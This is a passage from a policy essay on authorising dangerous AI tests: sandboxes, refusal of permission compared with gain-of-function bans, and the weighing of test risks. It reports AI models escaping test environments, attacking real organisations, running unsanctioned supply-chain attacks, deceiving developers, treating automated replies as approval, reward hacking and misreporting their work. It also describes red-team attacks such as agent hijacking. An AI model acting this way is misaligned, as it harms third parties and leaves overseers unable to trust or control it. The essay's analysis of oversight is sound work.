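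There is more evidence from finance, where Britain opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. Marcelin cites studies suggesting that these schemes reduced legal uncertainty and increased investment in financial technology companies. These outcomes benefit companies and investors, but a scheme could achieve them without protecting customers. Marcelin also cites a World Bank warning that extra paperwork and a shortage of resources could outweigh the benefits.

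Staffing may be the hardest problem. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, identifies capacity, coordination and attractiveness to providers as the main challenges for EU countries. Capacity affects attractiveness, because a company has little reason to join a scheme whose staff can't answer its questions. A sandbox with a few skilled staff could supervise a dozen recruitment tools, but would struggle to supervise even one frontier model.

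### Do the schemes fit frontier models?

These schemes suit a product with a defined use. The authority can decide who should take part in a trial of a recruitment tool, what would count as a mistake, and how to correct one. But a frontier model has thousands of uses, including some its developer hasn't thought of. The AI Act's definition of a real-world test refers to the system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider specifies. If a trial were designed around helping programmers, the authority would learn little about how the same model behaves when someone asks it to plan a burglary.

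Article 60 also applies only to high-risk systems, and a general chatbot isn't automatically one of them. Its developer can put it on sale in Europe without asking for a real-world trial. Developers of frontier models have separate duties under Article 55, but these don't include getting a regulator's approval for a gradual release.

It is also hard to get consent from everyone a test might harm. Under the Act, a *subject* is someone who takes part in the test. A programmer who agrees to try an AI agent is a subject, but the owner of a website that the agent attacks is not, and nobody could have asked for her consent without knowing that the agent would attack her site. The company would owe her compensation if it were legally liable, but she would have to find out which agent attacked the site and prove her loss.

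A limited release is also impossible to enforce if the developer lets participants download the model. One participant could copy it and give it to anyone, and the copies would still work if the regulator ended the trial after six months.

Sandboxes and waivers mostly relax duties, allowing a company to try a product before it has finished the paperwork, obtained a licence or satisfied every rule. They don't authorise the company to do something dangerous in order to measure the danger. A developer that wants to find out whether its model can run a cyberattack gets little help from a reduced fine for incomplete technical documentation. The developer probably needs no permission for an attack that stays on its own network, and Article 57 leaves it liable for the damage if the attack gets out.

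### The releases that developers staged themselves

The most prominent limited releases of 2026 did not go through a sandbox. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company decided not to offer it to the public and instead gave access to a limited group of organisations, including large technology companies and some that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair their systems before criminals obtained a similar model.

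OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely in September, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI reserved the model's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. It classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk under its own safety framework. It planned to give more people access and loosen the restrictions later.

Anthropic limited who could use its model, while OpenAI mainly limited what people could do with its model. Limiting who has access is simpler to enforce because a company can close an account, but it excludes honest people who would benefit. OpenAI's method lets far more people use the model, but it depends on filters recognising hacking requests however they are worded.

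Both companies had good reasons to restrict their models, and both could have released them with fewer restrictions. But they also made the decisions a regulator would make in a formal scheme. Anthropic chose who received Mythos Preview. A small company that makes software for hospitals might have needed it as much as a large bank did, but had no right to apply or appeal. With Astra, OpenAI decided how good the safeguards had to be, and will decide when to relax them. It competes for customers, so it has a reason to relax them early.

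A regulator's approval could have given outsiders some rights. The regulator could have published the criteria for access, required the company to report incidents, and set out what the company had to show before admitting more users. It could also have stopped the release. AISI tested both models but could not stop the release.

Requiring approval would also have had drawbacks. The organisations that received Mythos Preview were trying to fix flaws before attackers found them, and a three-month wait like the one the EU allows could have left those flaws open for longer. An official might also have approved the release without understanding the model, and the company could then have cited the approval if something went wrong. A regulator would need to decide on a release like this within days, and few have the staff to do that well.

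### Are sandboxes just deregulation?

Critics can fairly object that sandboxes let regulators weaken rules without defending the decision in public. A legislature would have to debate and vote on repealing a safety rule. If a regulator suspends the rule for one company, then for ten more, the effect may be similar, but most people won't notice.

Some supporters openly want sandboxes to lead to simpler rules. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, describes a Commission proposal on sandboxes of all kinds as "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification", and thinks it could help build a shared European culture of innovation. EU governments agreed a version of that proposal in December 2026, as a non-binding recommendation. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, it allows temporary exemptions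 from legal requirements, but also calls for procedures to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm.

Companies have a financial reason to look for the easiest scheme. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems. It examines how a company could follow the Act's wording while defeating its purpose, for instance by using the exemption for scientific research. It gives the precedent of Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in international whaling rules. A company could do much the same by calling an ordinary launch a trial, though the paper isn't about sandboxes. Marcelin adds that companies may choose whichever country runs the least strict sandbox, and the Act makes this more tempting by requiring other EU countries to recognise participation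 in it.

Supporters can reply that the alternative to a supervised trial is often an unsupervised launch. This argument is strong for products that need no approval before sale, including most AI products in Europe. A company with such a product remains liable for damage in a sandbox. It also has to show a regulator its plans and accept that the regulator may stop the trial, so a company that only wanted to avoid scrutiny would do better to stay out.

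The reply is much weaker where a company would otherwise need a licence. Without Utah's agreement, Doctronic's AI couldn't renew prescriptions on its own, so the state has allowed a risk that the law used to prevent. That may still be the right decision, since patients who run out of medicine can come to harm while they wait for a doctor. But the state should have to show that the trial is worth the risk, and it can do that only if it counts the mistakes and publishes them.

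The SANDBOX Act is the scheme most open to the objection. A trial needs to end so that someone can judge the results, but the bill's waivers could last ten years, which is longer than many AI products will last. The bill would also treat an agency's silence as consent. The EU's 30-day rule has the same fault, though the EU at least limits the test to a year and requires participants to consent.

Publishing the results would make it easier to tell a real trial from a quiet exemption, but the AI Act requires only partial publication. National authorities must publish their annual reports on sandboxes, or extracts from them, and the reports must cover incidents and lessons learned. The exit report on each product stays confidential unless both the company and the authority agree to release it. If a trial went badly, neither the company nor the authority that spent a year supervising it has much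 reason to agree.

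## Refusing permission for tests that create the danger they measure

The four positions so far differ over who should run dangerous tests and how closely to supervise them. The fifth position is that some tests should not get permission at all, because running them creates the danger they are meant to measure.

Anthropic ran an experiment of roughly this kind in 2026. It collected 80 training environments (automatically scored tasks) where models had cheated or could have, and deliberately trained a large Claude model on them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the resulting model would do harmful things to get a high score. In simulations, it tried to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems. To satisfy an automatic grader, it was also willing to give advice on building biological weapons. Another AI model made up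 the results of its actions, so the attacks never reached a real computer.

The experiment was useful. Anthropic's ordinary models behaved much better in the same simulations, which suggests that cheating during training can cause dangerous behaviour. But the experiment also created a dangerous model, which Anthropic then had to guard or delete.

Most safeguards-off tests don't give a model new abilities. They temporarily switch off a filter on a model the company has already built, which makes its existing abilities available to whoever is using it. The case for refusing permission is therefore stronger for tests that retrain a model than for tests that only question it.

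### The case for refusal

A tester who succeeds ends up with something dangerous, such as a recipe, a working attack or a retrained model. Her failure wouldn't prove that nobody else could succeed, so she has a reason to try harder. A testing programme therefore tends to produce the most dangerous results its staff can achieve, and someone has to keep those results secure.

OpenAI has accepted part of this argument. In August 2026 it said that building and testing models in-house gets riskier as their abilities improve, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. The company said this to explain why it had slowed its training, but it did not conclude that it should stop testing.

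Official approval could also make a dangerous test respectable. An engineer who would refuse her manager's request to build a model that helps with biological weapons might agree if a minister had approved it in writing. Once one company has a permit, its competitors can ask for one too. The government would have a reason to defend the programme, since it would share the blame for a test that went wrong.

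A passed test can then become a reason to go faster. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in its risk report were followed. Anthropic may have been right, and Axios did not accuse it of misusing the assessment, but the example shows how a safety assessment can support a decision to continue. An assessment can also lead to more caution. According to the same article, OpenAI tightened its safety practices after finding that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The objection is most convincing where a company chooses its own tests and decides what counts as passing.

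A regulator who permits a test also assumes that someone will notice if it goes wrong. According to a letter to Anthropic published by Rep. Casar's office, the first break-in by the company's models, in April 2026, "went undetected for roughly three months". The complaint is about supervision, but it also supports refusing permission, because a regulator who relied on the company's reports would not have known about the break-in either.

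People who want to slow or halt frontier development don't have to support refusing permission for these tests. They might want more tests, because dangerous results are some of the best evidence for a halt. Anthropic believes the world would benefit from a verifiable way to pace the whole industry, and it still runs tests with safeguards off.

*Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, an online forum post, discusses whether people should give AI systems dangerous abilities in order to study them, but doesn't take a side. It also raises the problem of how anyone could test a proposed safety method before it was needed if the answer is no. The term "gain-of-function" comes from virology, where governments have argued over a similar question for more than a decade.

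### Making pathogens more dangerous in order to study them

*Gain-of-function* research changes an organism so that it can do something new. In the disputed cases, the organism is a pathogen and the change may help it spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect a different animal. The research has medical uses. For example, scientists may adapt a virus to infect mice so that they can test a drug on mice before testing it on people. The fear is that an enhanced pathogen could escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic.

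Studies of how H5N1 bird flu spreads set off a public argument in 2011 and 2012. In October 2014, after that argument and some unrelated laboratory incidents, the Obama administration paused federal funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS (Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues, *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, 2023). The government lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a framework for reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them. A broader review policy followed in 2024.

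In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for research that might be "dangerous gain-of-function". The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued notices in May and June on how to carry out the order, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, sets the permanent rules. It replaces the earlier review frameworks and bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), its director, Jay Bhattacharya, called this the first explicit prohibition.

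The policy's opening paragraph comes close to the case for refusal. It states that where the risks clearly outweigh the benefits, research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomed the ban in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. He is a virologist who has campaigned against risky experiments, including those that turned bird flu into a possible human pathogen. His argument is about viruses, and he did not extend it to AI tests.

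### Definition, benefit and enforcement

The policy lists seven dangerous outcomes, such as making a pathogen easier to spread or bringing back an extinct one. It bans funding for a project that has "a substantial risk" of producing one of them, if the project could also do serious harm to society. A project that "could potentially" produce one can still get funding after an independent body has reviewed it. Researchers therefore have to judge before they start how likely a dangerous result is, but Schuerger and colleagues point out that scientists often can't predict whether a change will make a pathogen stronger or weaker.

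Even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, has doubts about the policy's wording and thinks the policy could be either too lax or too strict, according to the Chinese site Huxiu's *Why New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial* (2026).

A similar rule for AI would be harder to apply. People test new models because they don't know what the models can do, so a ban on tests with a substantial risk of producing something dangerous would require testers to know beforehand much of what the tests are meant to find out. In addition, almost all AI research gives a system some new ability. One reply to the forum post made this point about technology in general and concluded that what matters is how dangerous the new function is.

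Scientists also disagree about the benefits of experiments on potential pandemic pathogens. Some think they have never been worth the risk, while others consider them essential to public health. Schuerger and colleagues found about 7,000 papers, published between 2000 and mid-2022, in which researchers had strengthened or weakened a pathogen. About 24% were related to vaccine development. Only some of the papers involved high-risk pathogens, and weakening was more common than strengthening. The figures are therefore little evidence of whether the most dangerous experiments were worthwhile, but they do show how much ordinary research a badly written ban could stop.

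This may already have happened. Huxiu reported that 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 were still suspended in September 2026. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. Other specialists fear it will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

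A footnote to the ban's definition requires officials to weigh a project's contribution to treatments and vaccines against the harm it could do, and the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products. A government that refused dangerous AI tests would probably need similar exceptions, and companies would then argue that their tests qualified.

The enforcement powers depend on federal money. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. A false declaration could also expose it to a claim under the False Claims Act, which punishes people who cheat the government, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Researchers themselves declare whether their work is dangerous, and the review body may audit up to a quarter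 of the cases in which they declare that it is not. The government concedes that it would need new legislation to stop all such research, including privately funded work.

A funding ban would have little effect on frontier AI, because the companies that build the models mostly pay for them with private money. To stop a test, a government would need to make it a criminal offence or require developers to hold some kind of licence.

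### Where the comparison with software fails

The American ban largely leaves software out. Researchers may use purely computational methods to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The ban applies once someone proposes to make a dangerous design in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House will convene a group to monitor developments in the software.

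That distinction makes some sense in biology, because a design can't infect anyone until someone makes it, but much less sense in hacking, where a working program is both the design and the weapon.

A retrained model is also easier to copy than a virus, which a laboratory has to grow, store and ship. The model is a file that a thief can copy without removing the original. On the other hand, a developer that still controls every copy can delete them all, and a model can't infect the technician who handles it.

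Refusing permission is also less effective when a model is easy to copy. The developers of Evo, a model that works with genomes, tried to prevent misuse by leaving out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. Within weeks of the model's publication, other scientists had retrained it on viruses that infect humans. They used a harmless family of viruses, but Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues warn in *AI and biosecurity* (2024) that retraining an open model is often much cheaper than building a new one. Even if a regulator had barred Evo's developers from testing whether the model could be retrained this way, anyone who downloaded it could still have tried.

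AI tests are also much faster. The pathogen review body has about 90 days to consider a single project. When Anthropic checked its hacking tests in July 2026, it had 141,006 runs to review, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Officials could not approve each run individually, so a permit or a refusal would have to cover a whole class of tests.

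The most important difference is that an enhanced virus may not exist until the experiment makes it, while a powerful AI model already exists before the test because a company built it to use or sell. If a government refuses to let anyone test that model for hacking, the model can still hack, and nobody knows how well. To remove the danger, the government would have to stop the company from training the model, which is a much bigger decision.

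### Harmless stand-ins

Some tests can measure a dangerous ability without producing anything dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that physically testing whether a model can design or make a pandemic pathogen "may be risky in itself". They suggest testing instead whether AI-controlled robots could make a harmless pathogen from scratch without human help. Evaluators would decide beforehand what result should cause concern, such as the AI fully automating a certain percentage of the steps.

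Capture-the-flag exercises are a well-established equivalent for hacking. In them, a model breaks into a made-up company's network to find a hidden piece of text.

The less a stand-in resembles the real task, the less reliable its results are. A harmless virus might grow easily from published instructions, while a dangerous one might need a technique that only a few specialists know. A model could then do well on the exercise and still be little help to a terrorist. The test could also understate the danger if a model knew a lot about one dangerous pathogen but little about laboratory work in general.

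Retraining makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose evaluators had tested Evo on viruses that infect bacteria. A good score would have overstated what the published model could do with human viruses, because its developers had left those out of the training data. But it might have been a fair indication of what the model could do after someone retrained it on human viruses.

Stand-ins also reveal little about safeguards. A filter designed to block questions about anthrax should let through questions about yoghurt, so a harmless question can't show whether it blocks dangerous ones. A developer can partly solve this by sending forbidden requests to the filter alone, without letting the model answer. That shows which requests get through, but not how useful the model's answers would have been.

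A test with a harmless target can still be dangerous if the AI agent can reach other targets. Anthropic's exercises used fictional companies, but a network error let its models break into real ones. Anthropic concluded that a capable agent can be a threat even when its test environment contains nothing sensitive.

Despite these limits, stand-ins are a sensible place to start. If an AI system can't make the harmless virus, there is usually little reason to let anyone test it on the dangerous one. If it can, a regulator may already know enough to require better safeguards, and the dangerous test would be worth permitting only if it added something more.

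### When developers stopped their own tests

Anthropic and OpenAI both halted tests in 2026 after AI agents got past the limits on their environments. Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it found signs that its models had reached the internet. Internal evaluations resumed after a brief pause, but external ones, which outside partners run on models before release, took longer. On 31 August, less than six weeks after the halt, the company announced that both were running again with new safeguards. Some high-risk training environments were still paused.

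OpenAI's August pause applied to training, while smaller-scale evaluations continued. It began a wider pause in September, after an agent in a training run reached the public internet on the 20th. The company stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. *Inference* means running a model after training. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI would end the pause once it had confirmed the gap was closed and had attacked its own systems to look for others.

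OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, and announced this later that month. Its statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, also mentioned "internal inference" but not evaluation. Testing a model involves running it, so the evaluations have presumably resumed too.

To decide whether it could restart safely, OpenAI ran a test that was itself dangerous. It had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. One flaw OpenAI found during the exercise was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), attackers could have used it to run their own code on other people's systems. OpenAI reported the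 flaw, and Brotli's developers released corrected versions.

OpenAI's test uncovered a way to attack systems whose owners knew nothing about it, and someone who favours refusal could fairly object to that. But the flaw existed before the test, and a criminal who found it would not have reported it.

Neither halt shows what would happen if a regulator permanently refused permission. Both were short, and the companies set the terms for ending them. Outsiders had limited ways to check whether OpenAI was ready. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported in October finding other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

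### Who would still have the knowledge

The main argument against refusing permission is that attackers would keep looking for a model's weaknesses while the people trying to fix them could not. Anthropic argues that it tests models before release because it doesn't yet know what they can do, and that it needs the results to design safeguards. The case against refusal is especially strong for CSAM, because offenders already make these images. Refusing every application under section 111 would not stop them, but it would prevent law-abiding developers from checking directly whether their safeguards work.

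Refusal would also miss many of the tests that worry its supporters. A developer generally needs no permission to attack its own practice network, so it could carry on in private. The regulator would learn little about these private tests, after turning down the ones it could have supervised. Stopping private tests too would take an outright ban and inspectors who could tell a forbidden test from ordinary development.

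Supporters of refusal can fairly reply that the point about attackers assumes the model will be released. If a developer can't safely test a model, it could keep the model off the market, and attackers would then have to steal it. But this argument holds only if someone can stop the release. The European Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, but AISI and CAISI cannot. Where nobody has that power, refusing the test could leave the public with an untested model. The argument also fails for models that anyone can already download.

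Refusal makes most sense when an experiment would give a model an ability that outsiders could not easily give it. Bloomfield and colleagues single out models trained on especially sensitive data that is not widely available, such as new data linking a virus's genes to its capacity for pandemic spread. Suppose a company wanted to train a model on such data just to see how much more dangerous it would become. Most attackers couldn't repeat the experiment without the data, so refusing permission would not leave them knowing something that defenders didn't. If the company had no plans to release such a model, the public would lose little protection without the test. A similar test using data on harmless viruses might also answer much of the question.

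## Whether authorised testing removes more risk than it adds

Anyone deciding whether to permit a dangerous test has to weigh the harm it might prevent against the harm it might do. A test is worth permitting if

*d* × *H* > *q* × *h* + *C*

Here *d* is the fall in the chance of some later harm, and *H* is the size of that harm. The test itself does harm with probability *q*, and *h* is the size of that harm. *C* is the expected harm from leaked findings, which is the chance of a leak times the harm it would do. Each term measures the difference that permission makes, so a benefit that would have come without it doesn't count.

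### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer asks to test a hacking model with its safeguards off before release. The safeguards have a 40% chance of containing a serious weakness, and if they do, there is a 10% chance that criminals would use it in an attack costing £500 million. Without the test, the chance of the attack is therefore 4%.

The test has a 50% chance of finding the weakness, and the developer has a 50% chance of repairing it properly once it knows. The test would therefore prevent a quarter of these attacks and lower the chance of an attack from 4% to 3%. That would reduce the expected loss by 1% of £500 million, or £5 million.

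The test also adds risk. There is a 1 in 200 chance that an AI agent escapes during the test and does £100 million of damage, which is an expected loss of £500,000. A 1 in 1,000 chance that someone steals the results and uses them in an attack that does £500 million of damage adds another £500,000. The regulator should permit the test, because the £5 million of expected damage it prevents is more than the £1 million it adds.

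The answer changes with the assumptions:

| Case (all figures invented) | Later harm prevented | Added cost of accidents | Added cost of leaks | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests only if it gets permission | £5m | £0.5m | £0.5m | £4m better |
| The developer would have run the same test anyway, with a 1 in 50 chance of an accident | None | £1.5m less | None | £1.5m better |
| Nobody acts on the result | None | £0.5m | £0.5m | £1m worse |
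| Approval speeds up the release, so the chance of the attack rises to 4.5% | £2.5m more harm | £0.5m | £0.5m | £3.5m worse |

If the developer would have run the test anyway, a permit is useful only if its conditions make the test safer rather than just adding paperwork. Developers would usually run hacking tests on their own practice networks with or without a permit.

If nobody acts on the result, the test only adds risk. With these numbers, the test removes as much risk as it adds when a discovered weakness has a 10% chance of being properly repaired.

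Approval can speed up a release if a company treats it as proof that the model is safe. The model may then reach criminals before other organisations have repaired their systems. In the example, permission does more harm than good if the chance of the attack after the test exceeds 3.8%.

When a test could either prevent or cause the same harm, the size of that harm doesn't affect whether the test removes more risk than it adds. Suppose a test is meant to stop a model from helping someone start a pandemic, and the only serious danger is that a leaked result would help someone start one. The test is worth permitting if it lowers the chance of a pandemic by more than the possible leak raises it, however many people a pandemic would kill.

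Nobody can put reliable numbers on all these terms for a real test. The risk of an accident can be at least partly measured. In one of its tests, AISI found that agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Leaks are harder to count, since a developer may not know that someone has copied its findings. The harm also depends on what was leaked. Once a developer has repaired a filter, the prompts that used to defeat it are of little use to a criminal, but a workable recipe for a toxin is still dangerous.

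### Tests that led to repairs

In July 2025, experts from CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that they found two new security flaws. The flaws seemed useless at first because other protections blocked them. CAISI then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, which worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged into.

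OpenAI says this work and AISI's tests of its protections against biological misuse led to stronger safeguards. The tests therefore changed the product without affecting the decision to sell it. CAISI had early access but did its red teaming on the version OpenAI had already released. Criminals could have been looking for the same flaws, so CAISI's red teaming probably added little risk.

Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told The New York Times that the companies that receive its findings "actually strengthen their system with us". But AISI has found serious gaps in every leading model it has tested, so repairs to earlier models have not prevented gaps in later ones. To estimate the benefit, an outsider would need to know how much harder each repair made the next attack.

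### Tests that changed a release

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 changed how the company handled the model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes evaluations over "the past few days" that led the company to conclude, the night before, that it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities.

OpenAI later reported that Astra had built an attack that began when a browser opened a web file, escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. These results led to Astra's Critical rating, and OpenAI said it needed safeguards against criminals using the model and against the model acting without authorisation.

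The following month, test results led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. It announced the decision on 28 September, having planned to launch the model in October. According to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

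The amount of harm this prevented is harder to estimate. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months later. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of its behaviour but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably spared users a model that behaved worse than the one they already had, but its replacement was not clearly safer than GPT-6 Astra.

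The test results may not have been the only reason for the decision. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Still, OpenAI named specific faults and gave up a planned launch because of them, which makes this the clearest example of a test changing a decision.

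OpenAI's testing is weaker evidence for official permission, because the company was testing its own model for faults that are legal to test for. It didn't need a permit and would have run the tests anyway. The balance of risk is probably more favourable for CSAM testing, where permission could lead to tests that would not otherwise happen and the images can stay on a closed system. But no testers have been authorised yet, so there are no results to check this against.

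### Findings without a clear effect on release

AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, to see whether it would attack targets without permission. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's paper on the test, describes a simulation run by another AI model, usually Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 could go back and correct mistakes that would reveal the simulation. AISI switched off the filters that normally block hacking and could read Astra's full reasoning.

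In a *supply-chain attack*, the attacker corrupts software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed one in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

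Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Knowing this, a developer could improve the model's training or stop sending such vague replies.

No public evidence shows that the finding changed the decision to release Astra. OpenAI began the release on 3 September with its filters on, and AISI published the results on 28 September. AISI thinks the filters would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. OpenAI may therefore have known about the problem and reasonably decided that its safeguards were enough. But if it had already planned to use them, the test did little to reduce the risk from the release.

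The simulation may still be useful for later models. AISI drew on earlier incidents to design it, including the one in which its own agents acted against real organisations. Summaries of an agent's earlier work contributed to that incident. Long tasks need these summaries because a model can only read a limited amount of text at once. AISI included them in some scenarios but not others. Other testers can now look for the same fault without giving a model internet access.

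AISI's latest hacking test, published on 1 December, had more effect on advice to potential victims than on any model's release. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had built without deliberately leaving a way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

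Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra runs had a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The models developed new techniques and built their own tools. Those techniques would be worth stealing, so the test could add risk even though AISI ran it without internet access.

The result probably overstates the danger to a well-defended company, because no security team was watching the network, AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections, and a configuration error let the models start further inside than planned. But a larger budget or a human attacker's help might have made the models more effective.

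The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on computer security, responded by telling them to revisit their risk assessments. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, wants them to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to take old systems offline if they can't repair or monitor them. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The benefit depends on whether organisations that ignored the advice before will follow it now.

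### A supervised trial with laboratory novices

Some tests measure what people can do with a model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, asked whether AI would help beginners do the kind of laboratory work involved in building a virus. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters off.

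The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The staff taught them laboratory safety but not how to do the experiments. To complete the core sequence, a participant had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that is commonly used in research and isn't known to make people ill.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio between the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of beginners succeed without AI, that interval covers success rates with AI from under 2% to about 17%, so the result doesn't show that AI is useless to a beginner with bad intentions.

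The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The work was much harder than expected, so there were too few successes to compare. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, it would have needed about 320 people in each group by a standard calculation, four times as many as took part.

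Other results suggest that AI helped a little. Of the people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, though that difference could be chance. People with AI also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers later combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

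An ethics board approved the study. The researchers also consulted experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, who authorised publication of the results after considering the risks. Two of the funders, including the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, had a representative on that advisory group. This was a careful way to run a sensitive test, and the choice of virus kept the possible damage small.

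The benefit is harder to identify. The roughly twofold improvement the researchers had planned for is inside the confidence interval, so the trial neither confirms nor rules out the effect that biosecurity experts fear. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. A regulator considering a similar trial should ask whether it is large enough to change anyone's decision. If a small trial would be inconclusive, adding participants may be safer than running several inconclusive trials.

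### Why a failed attack does not prove safety

A red team learns something when it fails to make a model misbehave, but how much depends on how rare the fault is. Kaur (2026) calculates this effect in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1 in 1,000 hostile prompts. The chance that 520 independent prompts all get safe answers is then 59% (0.999⁵²⁰). If the model fails on only 1 in 10,000 prompts, the chance is 95%.

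The same number of safe answers can be strong evidence about a common fault but very weak evidence about a rare one. Suppose a regulator thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100 prompts or 1 in 200. After 520 safe answers, the probability of the higher rate falls to about 7%. If the two equally likely rates were instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same 520 answers would lower that probability only to about 44%.

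Kaur also ties the size of the test to the harm a wrong decision would do. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as harmful as delaying a safe one, a regulator starting from even odds needs 915 clean answers for a fault that occurs once in 100 prompts, and 92,097 for a fault that occurs once in 10,000. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions.

Real tests are often less informative than these figures imply, because many prompts are variations on one another. If a model refuses one version of a question, it will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds little information. The prompts may also differ from the ones real users send. Kaur found that prompts in two common test sets were more than three times as similar to each other as to a sample of ordinary chatbot requests. This comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble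 those of real attackers.

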